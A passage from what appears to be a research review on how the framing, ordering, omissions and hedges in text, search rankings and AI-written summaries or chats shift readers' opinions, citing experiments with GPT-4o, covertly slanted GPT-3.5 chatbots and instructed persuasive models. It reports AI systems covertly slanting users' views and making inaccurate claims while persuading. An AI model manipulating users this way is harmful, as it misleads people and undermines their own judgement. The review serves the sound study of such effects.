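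Frames may have even less effect when people already know which side they are on. In a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) found that voters responded to frames by reinforcing their existing partisan attachments, whichever way the frame pointed. An average can hide this, as in the earlier example of readers who polarise while their average view stays the same.

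Comparisons of how framing affects different groups of readers are unreliable when researchers choose the groups after the experiment. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024) reviewed framing experiments on climate change and reanalysed ten that compared political partisans. The differences between partisans often did not hold up under a more careful statistical model. Framing researchers also told them that null results are usually published only alongside significant ones. An evaluator who suspects that a health warning moves conservatives more than liberals should say so before collecting the data. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed framing through language more broadly and concluded that its effects are powerful but not inevitable, because people can reframe an issue for themselves.

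### What comes first

People often give extra weight to the first item in a list (*primacy*) or remember the last one best (*recency*). Primacy matters more in web search, because many people never reach the end of the results.

Epstein and Robertson published the best-known experiments on the order of search results in 2015, and Epstein submitted the paper to the US Senate with his testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (2023). They built a mock search engine with 30 real web pages about an election, spread over five screens. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, then said how they would vote before and after searching for up to 15 minutes. Everyone could open the same 30 pages. Only the order differed, with pages favouring one candidate at the top and pages favouring the rival at the bottom.

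The first four experiments used Americans and an old Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, whom they barely knew. The fifth used undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election. Epstein and Robertson's main measure was "vote manipulation power", the relative rise in the number of people choosing the candidate whom their ranking favoured:

> vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

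This measure makes the effects look larger than a difference in percentage points would. The last column below uses their vote counts to show the share of people, excluding control groups, who chose the favoured candidate before and after searching.

| Experiment | Participants | Relative rise | Share choosing the favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, openly biased order | 102 | 48.4% | 46% → 68% |
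| San Diego, one rival result moved up to fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 44% → 72% |
| San Diego, one rival result moved up to third place | 102 | 36.7% | 44% → 60% |
| US, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 50% → 69% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 34% → 37% |

The large US experiment also shows why the baseline matters. After searching, 70% of people with the pro-Gillard ranking chose Gillard, against 54% with a ranking that favoured neither candidate and 33% with the pro-Abbott ranking. The effect of the pro-Gillard ranking was therefore 16 percentage points compared with the neutral ranking, but 37 compared with the pro-Abbott ranking.

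Moving a rival result into the top four helped hide the bias. Nobody in the third San Diego experiment showed awareness of it, and in India only 0.5% of participants did. As Epstein and Robertson acknowledge, these figures probably overstate how well the bias was hidden, because the researchers asked participants only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them.

The Indian result is the most relevant to a public argument about drug law, and it is by far the smallest. Epstein and Robertson write in their abstract that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more", but the full Indian sample shifted by about half that. They got 19.8% in India after excluding 56 people who had moved against the ranking they were shown. That adjustment is hard to defend, because removing people who moved in the opposite direction will always make an effect look bigger.

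Epstein and Robertson used these results to estimate how close an election would have to be for a search engine to decide it. They multiplied the share of voters with internet access by the share of those who are undecided and by the vote manipulation power. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the power is 25%, the winning margin is 2%. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* objected that this assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter, when some don't use search engines to learn about candidates. Epstein and Robertson also could not rule out that the effect is temporary, since they asked people for their votes right after the search.

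A later study, again led by Epstein, reproduced the basic result in three new experiments with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*). Biased rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 39.0%. A banner warning that the ranking favoured a named candidate cut the rise to 22.1%, and labels beside each result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the two candidates' pages eliminated the rise.

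*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested biased search rankings on topics rather than candidates: whether AI is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The participants were 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on their topic. The number of people holding the view favoured by the rankings rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. On an 11-point scale, groups shown opposite rankings ended 1.81 points apart on AI and 2.35 points apart on fracking, which works out at a d of about 0.6 and 0.8. Each AI group differed from the control group by a d of only about 0.3.

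### Is it the order or the reading?

A biased ranking could influence readers in two ways. People might give more weight to whatever they read first, or they might read more from the side at the top. These effects are hard to tell apart with 30 results on five screens, because most people spend most of their time on the first screen.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the order of search results alone changes attitudes. They gave 364 people with mild opinions one page of ten search results on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Five results supported the claim and five opposed it, and only their order varied. The researchers published their plan before collecting data. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whether the ranking was mixed or put one side entirely on top. In a Bayesian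 test, the data were 8.56 times more likely if the ranking made no difference than if it made one.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the main test measured the size of attitude changes but not their direction. A reader who moved one point towards zoos counted the same as one who moved one point away, so a ranking could have pulled people towards the favoured side without affecting the result. In an unplanned analysis of direction, the researchers found signs of such a pull. With the most extreme rankings, attitudes on a seven-point scale moved 0.50 points towards the claim when supporting results came first and 0.17 points away from it when opposing results came first. The effect size (d) was nearly 0.5.

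However, these readers had also clicked on different pages. Supporting pages made up 74% of what people opened when those pages came first, and 32% when they came last. Among 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, the order made no detectable difference, although only a fairly large difference would have been detectable in a group that small. Rankings therefore seem to influence people mainly by determining what they read.

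That changes what the search experiments imply for an assistant. Someone who reads all of Answer A sees the case for legalisation even though it comes last, so putting the risks first probably matters less than Epstein and Robertson's figures suggest. The order could matter more in a long answer that people abandon halfway, or when an AI summary sits above a list of links. In some ways the search experiments are better evidence about omission than about order, because most people never see an argument on the fifth screen.

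People with firm opinions may react differently. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) gave opinionated participants the same 40 search results in rankings that varied in bias. Those with biased rankings read more pages that opposed their own view but interacted less with the results page, and 19% of users abandoned the search. The researchers suspect a backfire effect, in which opposing material drives people away or hardens their views.

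### Leaving an argument out

The oldest experiments on omission compare one-sided messages with two-sided ones. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield played American soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would last a long time after Germany's defeat. Some soldiers heard only the arguments for a long war, and others also heard some reasons to expect a short one. The one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed with its conclusion, and the two-sided talk on men who didn't.

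The effect of one-sided messages also seems easy to undo. In 1953, Lumsdaine and Janis gave people a one-sided or two-sided argument about how soon the Soviet Union could produce large numbers of atomic bombs, and later gave some of them the opposing argument. This removed most of the one-sided message's effect, but people who had heard the two-sided version held on to their views better. A reader of Answer A who later hears about criminal records might therefore return to their earlier view. But a reader who relies on the assistant may not hear that argument anywhere else.

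Mentioning an opposing argument doesn't necessarily make a message fairer. In a 1999 meta-analysis, O'Keefe found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refuted the opposing arguments, and slightly less persuasive if they only mentioned them. An assistant that raises the criminal-record argument only to dismiss it could therefore sway readers more than one that leaves it out, yet it would score better on an audit that only checks whether both sides appear.

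A writer can also mislead deliberately with true statements, which Rogers and colleagues (2017) call *paltering*. They found that negotiators who palter tend to consider it more ethical than lying, but people who discover they have been misled this way judge it about as harshly as a lie. An assistant may omit information without intending to mislead, but the user still lacks that information.

Most of these studies remove a whole side of the argument. For Answer A, an evaluator wants to know what one missing argument does. The simplest test would start with Answer B and use three versions:

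- the full text;
- the text without the argument about criminal records;
- the text without a sentence of similar length that favours neither side, which would first have to be added to all three versions.

The last version is needed because shorter texts may be more persuasive or easier to remember, whatever they leave out. The evaluator should ask readers for their opinions on legalisation and also ask them to list the arguments on each side. If people in the second group can still name the criminal-record argument, they knew it already, and omitting it probably did little harm.

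To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, such a test needs about 15.7/d² participants per group. A d of 0.2 requires roughly 390 people per group, and a d of 0.1 requires about 1,570. Omitting one sentence could easily have an effect smaller than 0.1, which an experiment with 100 readers would probably miss.

### Hedges, warnings and false balance

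Unlike framing, order and omission, hedging is often a duty, because a writer who knows that a figure is uncertain ought to say so. Developers have sometimes worried that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust everything else.

Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust by giving people news-style texts about facts such as unemployment figures, including in an experiment on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a single number, some saw the number with a range, and others saw a sentence saying that the true number could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty. The numerical range reduced their trust in the number only slightly, while the vaguer verbal version reduced it more.

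So an assistant can include a precise hedge with little loss of trust. The result also suggests that the one-sided hedging in Answer A may lead readers to discount the benefits of legalisation, because "might" and "could perhaps" are vague verbal hedges.

A vague safety caveat may fail to protect anyone, though the earlier warning about cannabis in a biscuit is at least specific. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues, who gave people search results split evenly between pages for and against vaccination. A general warning about misleading information had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless it came with clear factual information.

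A caveat can also create doubt where there should be almost none. This is *false balance*, or what Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". Dixon and Clarke (2013) had people read news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Readers of an article that balanced both positions were less certain that vaccines were safe, and more likely to think experts were divided, than readers of one that presented only the evidence against a link.

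Koehler (2016) found that people can misjudge expert consensus even when they are told how many experts are on each side. He showed people the number of economists who agreed and disagreed with various statements. Some people also saw a comment from one economist on each side. The people who saw the comments were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, even though they could also see the numbers.

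Adding a caveat can mislead readers as much as leaving one out. Suppose readers of a plain statement become 99% confident in it, and adding "but some experts disagree" lowers their confidence to 70%. The invented figures below show how far their confidence would be above or below what the evidence supports.

| Probability the evidence supports | Error after the plain statement | Error after the caveat |
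|---|---|---|
| 95% | +4 points | −25 points |
| 60% | +39 points | +10 points |

The same four-word caveat badly misleads readers about a well-established claim and helps them with a shaky one. Counting the caveats in an assistant's answers therefore doesn't show whether they are justified, because that depends on the claim each one is attached to.

This method works for "does heavy cannabis use increase the risk of psychosis?", because evidence bears on the answer. For "should cannabis be legal?", which has no correct probability, an evaluator can only check whether the assistant hedges equally uncertain claims on both sides to the same degree.

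### What carries over to assistants

Some of the mechanisms should work much the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Readers cannot weigh an argument they never see, and the strength of a counter-argument matters as much as its presence. The effect of trust may also carry over to assistants. Epstein attributes some of the influence of search rankings to everyday searches for simple facts, where the right answer nearly always appears at the top. In his testimony, he describes an experiment that put the answers to simple questions in random positions, after which biased political rankings had less influence. Users may come to trust an assistant in the same way because it reliably answers simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, and then extend that trust to its answers on drug policy, where it is less warranted.

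An effect size of d = 0.2 is a more sensible planning assumption for comparing Answer A with Answer B than the 0.5 found with uncontested frames, because Answer A contains some opposing arguments, many readers already have views on cannabis, and published averages tend to be too high. A single hedge or a change in order would probably have a smaller effect. The experiments also suggest a simple remedy, since alternating the two sides removed the effect of a biased ranking, whereas explicit warnings only reduced it. An assistant could likewise alternate arguments for and against legalisation, provided it made both equally strong.

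Search results differ most obviously from an assistant's answer in the number of sources the reader sees. Epstein and Robertson's participants could open 30 pages by different writers and see that they disagreed. An assistant combines its material into a single fluent answer, which gives the reader fewer signs that anyone disputes it. The nearest earlier equivalent is the *featured snippet*, a short extract that a search engine displays above its results. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, found that people tended to follow the position a snippet took on topics such as school uniforms and to borrow its reasoning when explaining their views. An answer that discusses legalisation only as a health question might likewise lead people to argue about it only in those terms.

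Conversation could weaken or strengthen these effects. Unlike a newspaper reader, a user of an assistant can ask for the best argument on the other side, and one question might undo an omission. But a user who doesn't know that an argument is missing has no particular reason to ask, and an assistant can answer each objection as it comes up, which a fixed text cannot.

Most of these experiments also tested a single exposure of a few minutes. Epstein and Robertson speculated that hundreds of exposures would make the effects stronger and more stable. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinion. Newspapers and campaigns usually face rivals that push the other way, but someone who takes every question about drugs to the same assistant gets the same default each time and may never see a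 competing frame.

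## Experiments on AI-written summaries

A summary is the easiest kind of AI answer to test on readers, because researchers can generate it once and show the same text to hundreds of people. Search engines such as Google and Bing also now put summaries on their results pages, so people read many that they never asked for.

### History from GPT-4o and from Wikipedia

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading an ordinary AI summary of a historical event affects people's political opinions. It distinguishes *prompting bias*, which a user introduces by asking for a slant, from *latent bias*, which appears without such a request and so is the only one of the two that can slant a default answer.

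The study's 1,912 American participants each read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers walked out. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups for courses on the history and culture of students of colour, which led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative one. The researchers produced the liberal and conservative versions by giving the model political opinions drawn from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

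After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
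| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |

All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The default summaries shifted readers' opinions about half as much as summaries written to be liberal, and both kinds would have passed a fact-check.

A d of 0.14 is still small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries is more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance to one leaning towards "somewhat liberal", but that description depends on the two averages falling on either side of 3.5.

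The evidence that the default summaries had an effect is also weaker than the evidence that the liberal framing did. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the liberal framing moved every group by about 0.2 points. The default summaries had no statistically significant effect on any group, and a Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. This is hard to reconcile with the overall effect, because the average could hardly have moved if none of the groups did. The most likely explanation is that the default summaries had a small effect and the groups were too small to detect it. If the groups were equal in size, each comparison had only about 160 people per condition, enough to reliably detect a d of about 0.3 but not 0.14. Chance may also have inflated the overall result.

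The conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives, moving them 0.17 points to the right. The Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect on liberals. Liberals may resist conservative accounts of history, or, as Shu and colleagues suggest, the instruction to write conservatively may have conflicted with the model's own leaning and produced less persuasive text. If the second explanation is right, a business that tried to cancel out a liberal default by asking for a conservative tone might get a weaker answer instead of a balanced one.

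The researchers got the "default" summary by telling GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher, so it wasn't quite what a user would get by typing a question into ChatGPT. GPT-4o's summaries still had a liberal framing when the researchers used a simpler instruction, and the researchers found the same framing for many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. Those checks covered only the text, so they don't show how readers would respond. The size of a latent bias may also vary between models.

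### Wikipedia is a reference, not a neutral point

Wikipedia is a sensible comparison for this experiment because many people would otherwise have looked there. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell contrasts Wikipedia's emphasis on transparent editing with the opaque development of chatbots. But transparency only helps readers find out how an account was written. Wikipedia's editors still had to decide how much space to give the strikers' demands and how much to the disruption the strike caused, and nobody has established that they chose the right balance.

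Shu and colleagues also had no group that read nothing, so they could measure the difference in opinion between readers of the two sources but could not tell which source had changed people's views. The invented figures below are all compatible with their results.

| Average opinion without reading (invented) | Effect of Wikipedia | Effect of the default AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0 | +0.10 |
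| 3.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3.57 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3.70 | −0.23 | −0.13 |

In the third row, Wikipedia made people more conservative and the AI summary had no effect. In the last row, both made people more conservative, but the AI summary had a smaller effect.

Adding a group that read nothing would show which row is right, but not which account is fairer, because learning accurate history ought to change some opinions. It is hard to see what harm a more liberal account of a 1919 strike would prevent, so the AI's extra leaning counts as viewpoint shaping if Wikipedia's version is fair. If Wikipedia underplays the strikers' case, the AI may have corrected it. Historians could help by judging both texts without knowing which one the AI wrote.

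The comparison also doesn't show which features of the AI's text mattered. GPT-4o's text may have differed from Wikipedia's in content, order and wording, and the experiment tested any such differences together, as a comparison of Answer A with Answer B would.

### Warnings on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, controlled the content more tightly. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page for a search such as "what should I know about raw milk?" The other topics were fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Every page had twelve short results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

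For 396 people, the page contained only these results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. The summary was written from the same results by GPT-4o, which was instructed to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. According to Xu and colleagues, the summaries added no information to the page, so people could still read the other side just above or below the summary.

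Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), and said how likely they were to consume it and how they felt about a related policy. The researchers averaged the three ratings into an attitude score.

| Page | Attitude | Intention | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit summary at the top | 3.89 | 3.65 | 2.23 |
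| Benefit summary in the middle | 3.74 | 3.53 | 2.26 |
| No summary | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.18 |
| Harm summary in the middle | 3.17 | 3.19 | 1.89 |
| Harm summary at the top | 2.92 | 3.01 | 1.79 |

Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in their own direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms), even with the opposing results on the same page.

The harm summaries also lowered people's intention to consume the product (d = 0.21) and their policy score (d = 0.23), whereas the benefit summaries had no detectable effect on either. But when Xu and colleagues compared the strength of the two effects directly, the difference was not statistically significant, even for policy (p = .097). If warnings and reassurance were equally powerful, a gap at least as large as the one for policy would appear by chance about one time in ten, so these results don't establish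 that warnings are more powerful.

A lower "policy support" score in Xu and colleagues' study probably means more support for restrictions. The questions asked whether, for example, the sale of raw milk should be restricted, so taken literally, the lower score would mean that reading about the dangers of raw milk made people *less* willing to restrict it. But the researchers describe the change as matching the summary's stance, so they probably reversed the scale.

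They also report that AI summaries influence policy views in general. They base this conclusion on a joint test of both kinds of summary, which they adopted after registering their original plan. The harm summaries account for the result.

### Where the summary appears

Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top lowered attitudes by a further quarter of a point (d = 0.17). For benefit summaries, the same move produced a smaller change (d = 0.10) that was not statistically significant. The two changes did not differ significantly from each other (p = .457), so these results don't establish that position matters more for harm summaries. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

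Xu and colleagues attribute the effect on attitudes to anchoring. But people might also read a summary more carefully when it comes first, much as searchers open more of the pages at the top of a ranking. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, if an assistant always puts the health risks at the top, the warning will probably affect the reader's opinion of the product more than it would further down.

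The benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who said they knew less about the topic and among people who trusted AI more. Neither familiarity nor trust detectably altered how much the harm summaries changed attitudes. However, the researchers asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, and a persuasive summary could itself make someone feel better informed.

About three-quarters of the people shown a summary said they had noticed and read it. They rated the harm summaries as more useful than the benefit summaries, but no more trustworthy. Xu and colleagues suggest that people see a source that mentions risks as more honest. This explanation fits poorly with the trust ratings. People may instead find a warning easier to act on than a list of advantages.

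If the raters who help train assistants share the preference seen in these usefulness ratings, a developer could end up with a cautious default that looks like a safety policy but gets much of its strength from what raters happened to like.

### How close this comes to a warn-first default

Of the experiments on AI summaries discussed here, this one comes closest to testing Answer A. As with cannabis, people can choose whether to consume raw milk, and governments can restrict it. A harm summary at the top of the page resembles an answer that opens with health risks, and the experiment measured both personal intentions and policy views.

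Those two outcomes roughly match the distinction an evaluator needs to draw. A warning that makes people less inclined to drink raw milk may prevent some infections. If it also makes them more supportive of banning raw milk sales, it has changed their views on a question that involves liberty and small farms as well as health. The harm summaries moved both outcomes by about the same amount, so a developer shouldn't assume that a health warning affects only health decisions.

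However, this doesn't prove viewpoint shaping, because learning that a product can cause kidney failure is a good reason to reconsider whether shops should sell it. The evaluator would need to know whether a less one-sided summary could protect people equally well. Xu and colleagues compared one-sided summaries with no summary. They didn't test a balanced summary, with or without a warning at the end, so they didn't measure the effect of putting the warning first in an otherwise complete answer.

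The researchers also did not vary a safety rule. They told GPT-4o to list only harms, so the experiment doesn't show how often an assistant would write such a summary by default. An assistant with a real rule about health risks might mention both sides and give the risks only a little more space, which would probably affect readers less.

The average across four topics also combines different kinds of warnings, not all of which would necessarily prevent harm. The harm summary for raw milk named bacteria that cause serious illness. The one for genetically modified food repeated fears that it could alter human DNA and lead to cancer, and the researchers debriefed participants who had seen false information. According to the benefit summary for fluoride, it cuts tooth decay by about a quarter, so someone who avoided fluoridated water because of the harm summary might end up with worse teeth.

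The setting was also artificial. Participants looked at a fixed page on a topic they hadn't chosen, and they couldn't open the results. They answered questions immediately afterwards, so the experiment didn't measure how long the effects last. Someone who wanted to know about raw milk might read more of the page and rely less on the summary, or might stop after the summary.

### Reviews that sound better than they should

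AI summaries can also change the tone of their source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested six models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews. An LLM grader classified each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases on average.

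The UC San Diego team then tested whether a change in tone affects what people buy. According to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries chose the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the originals. The university reports this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

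These effects are large. Scored in the same way as the choice between two disease programmes, the difference in purchases gives a d of about 0.7, several times the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries in politics. But participants had little besides the reviews to go on, and few people have firm preferences about headlamps. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers. If so, 52% is close to an even split between rivals and doesn't mean that half the readers would have bought the product anyway.

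The researchers also picked summaries with extreme changes, in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports that only about 4% of review summaries from four of the models changed in this way. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models toned down praise more often than they added it. The 84% figure therefore describes the effect a badly distorted summary can have on shoppers, not the effect of a typical AI summary.

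Some of the recorded changes may not be errors either. In one example, a customer liked a tablet's apps and design, complained about its storage and battery, and said they were returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the apps, listed the complaints and ended with the return. The grader classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a person might well say the summary got the main point right.

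One of the paper's peer reviewers similarly objected that any summary has to choose what to emphasise and that the study had no human summaries to compare with. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use AI where human summarisers would be impractical, so the relevant question is whether the AI's bias is acceptable. Their reply is reasonable for a shop deciding whether to use AI summaries. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model adds its own slant still needs human summaries for comparison, because without them ordinary compression looks like bias.

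The study also found signs that the position of material in the source affected whether summaries included it. In 10.12% of summaries, the text was noticeably closer to the first third of the source than to the middle third. An assistant that summarises web pages could therefore leave out material because of where it appears on the page, without the reader knowing.

Telling a model to be fair did little to help. In the earlier version, the researchers instructed Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to omit any of the text or alter its sentiment. The rate of tone changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for news interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews. The share of review summaries favouring the opening rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. The model is small and now old, and stronger ones may follow such an instruction better, but the result is a good reason to test a fairness instruction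 before relying on it.

### Leaving out the weaknesses

None of these experiments varied only the hedges in an AI summary. They also didn't isolate omission, because a summary that listed only harms differed from the comparison page in other ways too. A field experiment on car sales comes closer to isolating omission. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website to see no review summary or one of six versions. Each version gave either a car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths, and was labeled "AI-generated", labeled "human editor-generated" or left unlabeled.

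Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raised the share of visits that led to a request for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.70%, but had no detectable effect on purchases. With the AI label, leaving them out lowered that share from 2.97% to 2.47% but raised purchases from 38 to 87 in groups of similar size.

Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believe an AI has processed many reviews, which makes both its praise and its criticism more credible. The praise gets them interested, and the criticism gives them something to ask the dealer about. But when they are about to spend roughly $62,000, the same criticism puts them off. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment measured what people did but not what they were thinking. The purchase figures also rest on small numbers.

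The labelled summaries are more relevant to assistants, because people who use an assistant usually know that an AI wrote the answer. The experiment removed every weakness at once, so it doesn't show what leaving out one argument would do, and buying a car is not much like forming a view on drug law. But the experiment does show how much the choice of outcome can matter, since someone who counted only requests for appointments would have concluded that leaving out a car's weaknesses discourages buyers.

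## Experiments on conversations and writing help

Results from fixed summaries may not apply to conversations, where the user can question the assistant, object to its answers or ask for the other side. Researchers have run two kinds of experiment on conversations. Some instruct the model to persuade people, which gives a rough upper limit on how much a conversation can change their views. Others leave the model at its defaults and test whether people's views change anyway. A large effect from a model instructed to persuade is weak evidence of what happens when someone asks an ordinary assistant about drug law.

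### How far a persuasive assistant can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of deliberate persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models about political issues drawn from a set of 707. The researchers told the model which stance to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's stance than people who had no persuasive chat. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

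Chatting with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Experiments on fixed summaries may therefore understate the effect the same slant would have in a chat. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Newer models are more persuasive than people with a lot of practice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the AI moved them by 12.9. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the debaters' effect was no longer detectable.

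These models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The 2025 experiments tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point.

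The 2026 experiments suggest the same thing. When the researchers restricted the AI to short messages at human typing speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI lost its advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so this result can't prove that the drop in claims was responsible. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The wording seems to have mattered less. The AI hedged less than people did, but it also used fewer words expressing strong conviction, and adjusting for both didn't reduce its advantage.

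The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, an average of 16.0% of claims were inaccurate, rising to 29.7% in the most persuasive set-ups. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims. Readers are a weak safeguard against false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

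A long answer whose facts mostly support one side could therefore shift opinion without any rhetorical tricks, even if its only purpose was to cover health risks thoroughly. For evaluators, counting the claims on each side is a sensible first check, although the earlier experiments on competing frames showed that several weak points may not offset a strong one.

A developer may also change an assistant's persuasiveness without meaning to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed were the same size and differed only in later training. The older version shifted people's views by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. A smaller share of the newer version's claims were accurate.

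### A slanted chatbot that nobody announced

Experiments on models with a hidden political slant are a little closer to the problem of defaults. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) recruited 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each person used a version of GPT-3.5 that had been secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The neutral version, which served as the control, imitated a neutral American.

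In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when those politics opposed their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

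The three chatbots used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = .07). But they stressed different topics. The conservative chatbot, for example, wrote more about security and citizens' safety. This is emphasis framing, and an audit that only looked for manipulative language would probably have missed it.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was biased. They were influenced about as much as those who hadn't noticed, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

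These results are also an upper bound, because the slant was far stronger than any a developer would knowingly release. On a standard political quiz, the neutral chatbot declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, while the conservative one declined on 6% and the liberal one on none. The model is old, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted.

In another task, participants used a chatbot to learn about obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act, an American law against trafficking in illegally taken wildlife. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. Perhaps it had a slant the researchers hadn't intended, or perhaps people who learn what the Lacey Act does tend to like it. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

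### An early test of ordinary chatbots

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, studied models that nobody had told to persuade. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 695 registered voters each had a short conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. All three models' responses tended to favour Biden. Before and after the chat, participants divided 100% between the two candidates, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%.

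Biden's lead in a simulated vote rose more, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, because the researchers counted any preference above 50% as a whole vote. An undecided person who moved from 50% to 51% gave him one more vote but barely changed the average preference.

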